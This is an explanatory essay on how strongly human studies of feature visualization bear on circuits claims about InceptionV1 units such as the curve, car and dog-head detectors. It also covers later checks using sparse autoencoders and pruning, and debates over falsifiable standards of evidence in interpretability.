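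The researchers don't claim that a feature visualization captures everything a unit does, any more than a variable name describes everything a program does with the variable. They like using feature visualizations to label units because a program can make them automatically and each is a single image, but exemplars or written labels could also be used. For the car unit, the researchers also made a feature visualization of all the incoming weights at each position. These pictures show the same arrangement of windows and wheels as the separate grids.

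If a unit is misnamed, its weights are still reported correctly, but the explanation of them is wrong. Suppose a unit that researchers call "wheel" actually responds to any dark ring. The car unit would still have positive weights from the "wheel" unit at the bottom of its receptive field, and would still respond to most photographs of cars. But a window above two black plates might also excite the car unit, which someone who believed the name would not expect.

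A name that leaves out a unit's second meaning causes more serious errors. Once the car signal has moved into the dog units, their feature visualizations may show mostly dogs. A researcher who sees a large weight from one of these units to a later vehicle unit will have to dismiss it as noise or invent a reason why dogs should matter to vehicles. Voss and colleagues say that their picture of the weights at each position fails for such units, because one image can't show several unrelated things.

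Mistakes can also spread from one unit to another, because the researchers use a unit's inputs as evidence of what it detects. If they misname an input, a wrong name for the unit it feeds can look well supported.

The weights provide some check against naming units wrongly. If the researchers had mixed up the wheel unit and the window unit, the weights would have appeared to place a car's wheels above its windows. Wrong names should usually make the weights look senseless, so a sensible pattern is evidence for the names as well as for the circuit. The strength of that evidence depends on how many circuits the researchers looked at before choosing which to publish, because a few sensible patterns will turn up by chance among thousands of units.

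Names based on photographs can also be wrong. An automated tool labels units by the concepts they correlate with most. It matched unit 372 of mixed3b to cats, but the researchers think the unit detects whiskers pointing left.

Even if every unit is named correctly, a researcher can misread the weights. InceptionV1's larger filters come after "bottleneck" layers, which have far fewer channels and are hard to interpret. The researchers skip these layers by multiplying the weights on either side, ignoring the ReLU in between. They sometimes do the same across whole layers. The result can be badly misleading, as with units that detect object boundaries.

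Those units respond when either side of an edge has fine detail and the other is smooth. Let $h$ and $l$ be the amounts of fine detail on the two sides. A simple boundary detector would compute $\max(0, h - l) + \max(0, l - h)$, as in the dog-head circuit. Without the ReLU steps this becomes $(h - l) + (l - h) = 0$, so multiplying the weights makes fine detail appear to have no effect on the unit, although it has a strong one.

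Voss and colleagues also don't know how much a unit's behaviour depends on its many small weights. They normally look only at the largest weights, and they suspect that the smaller ones could be important for explaining units with several meanings.

### Later checks and revisions

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) explains the gaps between the curve detectors. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network and tested the resulting directions with the same kind of drawn curves. Some directions closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to curves at orientations in the gaps, where no single unit does.

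Gorton also examined one of the units that respond to curves in two different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three directions: one for each of the two curves and one that still responded to both. She suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many directions at once. As the penalty increased, the double-curve direction weakened and the two single-curve directions strengthened, as one would expect if the unit combines two separate features.

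These results support the claim that InceptionV1 has curve features, and they are consistent with the original suggestion that features are directions. But they also show that the ten units are not the complete family. The researchers had missed some of the detectors because they looked at units one at a time, and no feature visualization or exemplar of a single unit would have revealed them. The evidence for the missing detectors comes from measured responses to drawings, so it doesn't depend on feature visualization.

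Gorton calls the paper a very early report and believes its examples are typical, but hasn't tested this systematically. A control with random mixtures of curve units would help, because a sum of two neighbouring detectors might respond most to a curve between them. She also found an error in a popular copy of InceptionV1 for a newer programming library, which matters to anyone repeating this work. One layer differed slightly from the original, and this significantly changed the model's behaviour.

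Other researchers have tested circuits by pruning, or removing, connections. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) credits the original circuits work with providing "strong visual intuition" for how simple features combine, and takes a more quantitative approach. One experiment examined a unit in AlexNet that appears to detect concentric circles, based on its feature visualization and exemplars. The researchers measured its responses to drawn arcs of different sizes and rotations, then pruned the network to keep only the connections that mattered for selected images.

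The part of the network that the researchers kept for an arc at one rotation still responded to arcs of different sizes, but not to arcs at the rotations that another part handled. So the unit seems to assemble circles from separate detectors for differently rotated curves, as Olah and colleagues describe for InceptionV1, and it doesn't need a separate set for each size. The researchers also found connections that inhibit the unit in response to corners, which helps it distinguish circles from squares. Feature visualization helped suggest what the unit detects, and the researchers then tested the suggestion with drawings.

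*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* applies pruning to all 1,000 output units of AlexNet. It measures circuit substitution accuracy, which reflects how well a pruned network can replace the original in computing one category. A typical category needed only 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned score. This is encouraging for the second claim of *Zoom In*, because if every category depended on nearly every connection, we would have little hope of understanding circuits separately. The method doesn't require naming the units, so it can't show that the connections it keeps carry out a computation a person could understand.

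More recent work tries to find circuits without a person tracing the weights. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) presents a method that starts from a query and searches for the parts of a vision model that represent the relevant concepts. Earlier automated methods concentrated on what matters for recognizing a category, while this one also looks for finer concepts and where the model encodes them. Such methods could make researchers less likely to choose only the tidiest circuits, though people would still have to interpret each circuit's parts.

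## Whether the human studies count against circuit claims

People in the experiments tried to read single units from pictures. The circuits researchers did this too, and then used their readings to explain how units work together. A critic might connect the two like this:

1. An explanation of a circuit depends on the names that researchers give its units.
2. Researchers name units by looking at feature visualizations.
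3. Feature visualizations tell people little that exemplars don't.
4. So explanations of circuits have weak support.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if all three premises are true. If feature visualizations add little to exemplars, researchers could name the units from exemplars alone and lose little. The argument shows at most that the visualizations are redundant. To cast doubt on the circuits, the critic also has to show that exemplars are a poor guide to what units do.

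The second premise is also too strong. For the curve units, the researchers relied on drawings, sorted photographs and weights as well as feature visualizations, but they had much less evidence for most other units.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A redundant picture can still do harm if a researcher treats it as new evidence. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a unit detects dogs' heads, $E$ its exemplars and $V$ its feature visualization. Bayes' rule gives the odds on $H$ for someone who has seen both:

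$$\frac{P(H\mid E,V)}{P(\neg H\mid E,V)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\cdot\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}\cdot\frac{P(V\mid E,H)}{P(V\mid E,\neg H)}$$

Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a unit detects dogs' heads. The unit's exemplars are eight times as likely if it does as if it doesn't, which raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. The feature visualization also looks like a dog's head. The researcher thinks this is ten times as likely if the unit detects dogs' heads, and ends up at 20 to 1, or 95%. But if a snout detector with the same exemplars would have produced much the same picture, the second factor is close to 1 instead of 10, and the researcher should have stayed near 67%.

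These numbers are invented, but they show how far the human studies can reduce confidence. The mixed condition of the occlusion study suggests that the last factor is small for people who look at a few images briefly, although the study can't show that it is exactly 1. Discarding the feature visualization removes only the confidence it added, leaving the 67% from the exemplars.

A researcher who is somewhat too sure of what each unit detects can be far too sure of the circuit those units form. The published car circuit has four units. If each unit's name independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 81%. At 67% each, it is 20%. Real names aren't independent, because weights that place wheels below windows make both names more plausible, but overconfidence can still compound across the circuit.

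### When neither kind of image is enough

The critic's argument is stronger without the comparison between feature visualizations and exemplars. People who study either kind of image often can't predict what a unit will do. They scored about 67% in the occlusion task with both kinds, and did worse in the prediction task when the query images were less extreme. Using exemplars to support the circuit claims therefore doesn't answer this argument.

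The participants' difficulties may not carry over to researchers. Zimmermann and colleagues report that participants typically took about 4 to 9 seconds per trial. All their trials, including pilots, took a little over 81 hours of participants' time, while the circuits researchers describe spending thousands of hours on individual neurons. The occlusion study's two lead authors scored only slightly higher than the public, but they were experts on the task and hadn't spent months testing these units with drawings and examining their weights.

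Olah and colleagues say that many units baffled them at first but usually turned out to have a simple explanation. One example is a family of units that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, which they hadn't expected to find. Someone who gives up after nine seconds would miss such a unit. But people who keep looking until they find a simple description will eventually settle on one even for some units that no simple description fits.

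A forced-choice experiment could test whether circuits researchers come to understand units through long study or only believe they do. The researchers would study 100 random units for as long as they liked and write a description of each. Other people would then use only the descriptions to predict the units' responses to new photographs. If 30 of the 100 descriptions worked, the error from sampling units would be about ±9 percentage points, small enough to check Olah's estimate that his team understood about 3,000 of 10,000 neurons quite well.

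Olah had some part in the experiments that now count against feature visualization. Zimmermann and colleagues thank "reviewers and commenters (e.g. Chris Olah)" on their previous paper for stimulating the new work, in a note on the web page for the occlusion study. Borowski and colleagues had already thanked him for clarifications during the first study. Neither acknowledgement quotes him, so they don't show whether he objected to the prediction task or what he thought of the occlusion task that replaced it.

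### Proposing a name and confirming it

The human studies matter more for a circuit claim when researchers used feature visualizations to test it than when they used them only to think of the hypothesis and then tested it in other ways.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field too often relies on visualizations alone. A striking image can give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. They say that visualizations of single units encourage people to assume that the picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the network's task, and that the unit's behaviour represents the network's.

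They illustrate the danger of the first assumption with an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár. Imagine a unit that responds to random noise, and more strongly the more probable the noise is. The most probable single image is the average one, which is plain grey, so a feature visualization would be a grey square. Yet actual noise almost never looks grey. An image for InceptionV1 has $n = 150{,}528$ numbers. If each varies randomly around grey with a standard deviation of 1, the image's distance from grey is

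$$\lVert x\rVert \approx \sqrt{n} \approx 388$$

and nearly all noise images are within 2 of that distance. The grey square is at distance 0, far from every image the unit would meet. Exemplars chosen from a collection of noise images would show static, which is a better guide.

Leavitt and Morcos cite *Zoom In* as one of many works that base their claims only on visualization or other qualitative properties. That is unfair to its account of the curve units, which also draws on a hand-built copy of the units and their responses to drawn curves. The description fits some of the article's other examples better. For the dog-head unit, Olah and colleagues say that a feature visualization and exemplars together are "already quite a strong argument", because the visualization establishes what causes the unit to respond and the exemplars show how it behaves in practice, including whether it responds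 to anything else.

The human studies count against this use of the images. In the mixed condition, people saw both kinds of image and still got a third of the trials wrong. The task was crude and the participants were quick, so the result doesn't prove that Olah and colleagues misread the dog-head unit. But it suggests that apparent agreement between two sets of pictures is weaker evidence than it seems. Olah and colleagues themselves suggest a better test, using a 3D model to produce dogs' heads at different angles.

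The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Leavitt and Morcos don't want researchers to give up on intuition, and they say a method can be valuable for suggesting a hypothesis that other methods test. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise exploring with feature visualizations but confirming by other means. The work on curves mostly meets this standard, except for the argument that a unit must be pure because every synthetic image of it shows a curve.

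### Checking one tool with another

Stephen Casper, who led the experiments with planted faults, objected to how Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had interpreted a unit with several meanings. The three had proposed the meanings from feature visualizations and then used exemplars to confirm them. Casper asked why not use exemplars from the start if they are good enough to confirm an interpretation. He pointed out that exemplars had also done better in the first human study.

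A commenter replied that *Feature Visualization* had already answered this by showing units whose exemplars look alike but whose synthetic images seem to show which part matters. Casper, posting as scasper, accepted that feature visualizations can add to exemplars, and said he had never heard anyone claim the visualizations were simply better. But he thought "more rigorous task-based evaluation and less intuition" would have made the approach much stronger.

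The commenter explains why someone would want both kinds of image, but doesn't show that the synthetic image is right when it suggests stripes and the exemplars suggest baseballs.

Exemplars and optimized images can mislead in different ways, so using exemplars as a check isn't circular. Photographs contain irrelevant things that appear alongside whatever activates the unit, while optimization can produce images unlike the network's normal inputs. Disagreement between the two is informative, as when they differed over whether unit 143 of mixed4a detects fur or the tops of dogs' heads. But both show only what activates the unit most strongly, so their agreement is poor evidence about moderate activations, where people's predictions got much worse.

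If Casper is right that nobody claims feature visualizations are simply better, the headline result of the first human study refutes a position that few people held. The occlusion study tested a claim that proponents had made in print, that optimization separates causes from things that merely accompany them. Its result is less dramatic but more relevant to circuits, because a wrong belief about what activates a unit can lead to a wrong explanation of the weights.

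### One unit and most units

The claim that unit 379 detects curves could be true even if every other unit in InceptionV1 were unreadable, so a low average score over randomly chosen units is almost no evidence against it. Likewise, ten well-studied curve units reveal little about the rest, because they are about 0.2% of the roughly 5,500 units in the Inception modules.

*Zoom In* also makes the general claim that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, is understandable. Olah and colleagues base this mainly on their experience of spending thousands of hours with individual neurons. The human studies are most relevant to this claim because they sampled units at random. In the occlusion study, people were at or only slightly above chance for most of the 18 units, which is hard to reconcile with the typical unit being easy to understand. The result is compatible with Olah's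 later estimate of 3,000 out of 10,000 neurons, which would be five or six of the 18 units.

Casper's other complaint was that Olah and colleagues picked a few examples out of very many without accounting for how many they could have picked. Even two neighbouring layers, mixed3a with 256 units and mixed3b with 480, have 122,880 pairs of units between them. If one pair in 10,000 had weights that looked meaningful by chance, there would be about a dozen such pairs to choose from.

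Chance is unlikely to explain the curve circuit, though. The weights between curve detectors follow the same pattern across many pairs, and the pattern rotates with the detectors' preferred orientation. Casper accepts that the work on curves was thorough enough to leave little room for doubt, but objects that detecting curves is a very simple task. The car circuit is more vulnerable to his criticism because *Zoom In* presents it as a single example, with no similar circuits to compare.

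### Replacing every feature visualization

If the human studies are correct that exemplars are at least as useful as synthetic images, researchers should have been able to support the circuit claims without any synthetic images. This is true of most of the claims, but not all.

| Claim | Status with only exemplars and the other tests |
|---|---|
| Unit 379 responds to curves | Survives, because of the drawings and sorted photographs |
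| Unit 379 has no important second function | Weaker, because the check on doubtful photographs used synthetic images |
| The curve units detect one thing at different angles | Survives, because of the rotated photographs |
| Simpler line and curve detectors feed the curve units | Survives, because of the weights and the hand-built copy |
| Unit 409 of mixed4b detects whole dog heads, not just snouts | Unsupported until someone tests edited photographs |
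| Left-facing and right-facing heads have separate pathways | Mostly survives, because photographs show which way a head faces |
| The car unit looks for wheels below windows | Uncertain, because photographs of cars contain both |
| Dog units in the next layer also carry the car signal | Survives if the weights from the car unit are large |
| Most units are understandable | Weak with or without synthetic images |

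Without feature visualization, researchers could misread the wheel and window units. The exemplars of both might be photographs of whole cars, and someone who had only those might call both units car detectors. The weights would then be puzzling, because one car detector would excite the later unit from below and the other from above. A feature visualization that shows only wheels would explain the difference.

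Researchers could probably do without a synthetic image to tell whether the unit responds to wheels or windows. A channel is a grid of activations, so they could mark where in each photograph the unit responds most and see which is closer. They could also cover the wheels and measure how much the response changes. The synthetic image would have saved them time, but the claim about the car circuit doesn't depend on it in principle.

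The claim about whole dog heads is different because its main support is the synthetic image. The strongest response in a photograph might be at the snout even if the unit also needs the eyes and fur around it. Only edited photographs could show whether the unit needs the whole head.

### A science of small claims

Olah and colleagues gave a more general reply in *Zoom In*, before the human studies appeared. They say that interpretability is a young field with no agreed way to judge results. Machine learning researchers tend to want benchmarks, and human-computer interaction researchers tend to want user studies. Olah and colleagues propose a third standard, borrowed from natural science, in which researchers make claims about a particular network that could turn out to be false. They object that the usual evaluations test whether a method is useful, not whether researchers are learning true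 statements.

A true claim about a circuit's weights remains true even if nobody finds feature visualizations helpful. But the forced-choice experiments also test whether looking at visualizations gives people true beliefs about units, which researchers need to interpret circuits. A participant who chooses a photograph is making a prediction about the network that can be checked against its activations.

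Olah and colleagues also argue that it is easier to make true statements about a small circuit than about a whole network, and that if the circuit is small enough, the statements can be checked mathematically. But such statements cover very little. Olah and colleagues hope that researchers can eventually break down statements about a whole model into statements about circuits.

A claim that could be refuted still gains little support until someone tries to refute it. Leavitt and Morcos rank hypotheses by how much they risk being refuted. They put the prediction that selective units exist near the bottom, because finding such units doesn't show that they matter to the network. A better hypothesis is that removing the units will lower accuracy. The claim that InceptionV1 contains curve detectors is near the bottom, however well the drawings support it. Olah's report that the network misclassified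 right-facing animals after he removed a head detector ranks higher.

Leavitt and Morcos have another reason to want such tests. They review experiments in which removing class-selective units, which respond much more to some categories than to others, often did no more damage than removing other units. They also trained networks to discourage class selectivity, and found that the networks could do without most of it and sometimes performed better. These results suggest that a readable unit isn't necessarily important. This applies more to dog and car units than to curve units, because curves occur in photographs of almost every category.

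Olah defended the focus on small circuits again in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He said neural networks are very easy to misunderstand, so it helps to have some pieces that researchers understand beyond reasonable dispute. He called being able to write a circuit's weights by hand "a very high standard". The researchers met that standard for the curve units, so at least for those units, this is a good answer to the charge that circuits research is only pictures.

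His interviewer also asked about scale, which Olah accepted was the main drawback of circuits. The largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, equivalent to less than 1% of InceptionV1's 6.8 million weights. Olah was hopeful partly because larger models might be easier to understand in some ways. The later study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no sign of this for the units of vision networks, although all of its networks were far smaller than the language models he had in mind.

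Olah was bolder about universality in the interview than in *Zoom In*. He said that the same features and circuits form in different networks, and that the networks are "literally learning the same weights". *Zoom In* had called the evidence anecdotal and warned that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies could have highly correlated responses even though they are different features. Similar pictures from two networks can't rule out mistaking different features for the same one. Someone has to compare responses to images that separate fur from bodies, and then compare the weights.

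Critics and proponents of circuits research also disagree about what it is for. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Casper said he thinks of interpretability mainly as a way to find and fix bugs in models, though he would never argue against the usefulness of basic discoveries. By his standard, a correct explanation of curve detectors is a small achievement. Olah and colleagues see it as the start of a science and compare it with Robert Hooke's microscope drawings. "The discovery of cells was a qualitative research result," they write. The comparison shows that qualitative work can be valuable, but not that any particular qualitative claim is true. Olah and colleagues themselves give the example of Schwann, who was wrong about how cells form.

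AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is harsher, listing feature visualizations first among findings that have not "stood the test of time". That verdict is reasonable for the hope that synthetic images would explain units better than photographs, but it is wrong about the curve detectors. Gorton found them again in 2024 with a different method, and also found some that the original researchers had missed.

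### Moving from units to directions

Defenders of circuits can also reply that the human studies should have tested features rather than single units. *Zoom In* says that features correspond to directions, and that single units are often, but not always, the most helpful directions to study. Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" networks into versions with purer features, or to train networks without polysemantic units. Later researchers pursued a similar aim with sparse autoencoders. On this view, people's trouble with units doesn't show that networks lack readable features.

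The reply is consistent with what Olah and colleagues said in 2020, so it isn't an after-the-fact excuse. But if many units mix several features, the weight between two units may not have a single meaning, so every circuit drawn with units needs to be re-examined. The curve circuit has held up better than most people could have expected, because some of the directions that Gorton found closely match the original units.

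The reply also makes the first claim of *Zoom In* harder to refute. A layer with a few hundred units has room for an enormous number of nearly independent directions, so if one is unreadable, a defender can always suggest another. Leavitt and Morcos propose a test that avoids this problem, using curves as their example. Researchers would remove units that respond to curves and measure how much accuracy falls for photographs of round objects. They would then silence a curve direction spread over many units and measure the fall again. If the network relies mainly on the direction, the second fall should be larger. The test would also need a random direction as a control, because silencing anything spread over many units might lower accuracy.

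The features a sparse autoencoder finds may depend on its training data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a language model in which researchers found a feature for refusing requests. They had trained the autoencoder on conversations, and the feature failed to carry over to ordinary web text. If a vision autoencoder depends on its training images in the same way, a circuit built from its directions might describe those images better than it describes the network.

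Casper was not convinced either. Before Anthropic, the AI company where Olah now worked, published its next paper on sparse autoencoders, he made ten predictions about what it would and wouldn't achieve. In *EIS XIII* (2024), he praised the experiments but said the paper "underperformed my expectations". Studying directions instead of units may address the complaint that units are hard to interpret, but not his complaint that the research isn't useful enough in practice.

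### What a circuit claim should have to show

More recent papers on standards of evidence focus less on pictures and more on what researchers infer from any measurement. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a model's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They think work on causes and mechanisms tends to meet Leavitt and Morcos's standard better than visualization does, but they find three recurring faults in it. Changing a supposed feature often affects several behaviours at once, the effect varies between similar inputs, and several features can appear to explain the same behaviour.

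They illustrate the problem of competing explanations with an invented model that translates English into Spanish. One of its neurons makes it choose the masculine word for "the". In the training text, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could therefore detect doctors, which would make the model biased, or men, which would not. No amount of similar text can show which it detects, so the researcher needs sentences about men who aren't doctors or doctors who aren't men.

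This is the dog-head problem without images, and it suggests that the weakness the human studies found is only partly due to feature visualization. If heads and snouts always appeared together, neither exemplars nor a perfect autoencoder trained on the same photographs would help the researcher tell a head detector from a snout detector. Lee and colleagues would accept the name "dog-head detector" only if it still held for unusual images.

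Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use the history of neuroscience to break the path from observation to mechanism into smaller steps. They say researchers should treat the choice of what to study, such as a unit or a direction, as a hypothesis. Researchers should then test whether the network uses the information there, what the component does with it, how the components depend on one another, and what stays the same in other conditions or networks. The answer at every step depends partly on the method of measurement, and they cite feature visualization as a method whose pictures can be only weakly tied to the computation.

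On this view, naming a unit correctly is an early step. The seven arguments for curve detectors in *Zoom In* show what the units respond to and how the weights produce that response. Later detectors for circles and spirals take input from the curve units, which is the evidence that the network uses them. None of the arguments involves removing the curve units to see what goes wrong.

Removing a unit can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region stopped the birds from singing, but permanently damaging it disrupted their song only temporarily. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other regions that depended on the silenced one. For the same reason, Olah's removal of the right-facing head detector shows that the unit matters, but not exactly what it does. Removing a detector for necks or for whole animals facing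 right might have caused similar mistakes.

The account of the dog-head circuit makes a more specific prediction that could distinguish these possibilities. If the two pathways fully inhibit each other, the final unit's output is $|L-R|$, where $L$ and $R$ are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, so an image with equal evidence for both gives zero. Removing the left-facing pathway sets $L$ to 0, so the unit's response to this ambiguous image should rise to $R$. A unit that simply adds up eyes, fur and snouts would respond less, or stay the same. The real pathways inhibit each other only partly, so the effect should be smaller than in the formula, but its direction would still be informative, and measuring it doesn't require anyone to look at a feature visualization.
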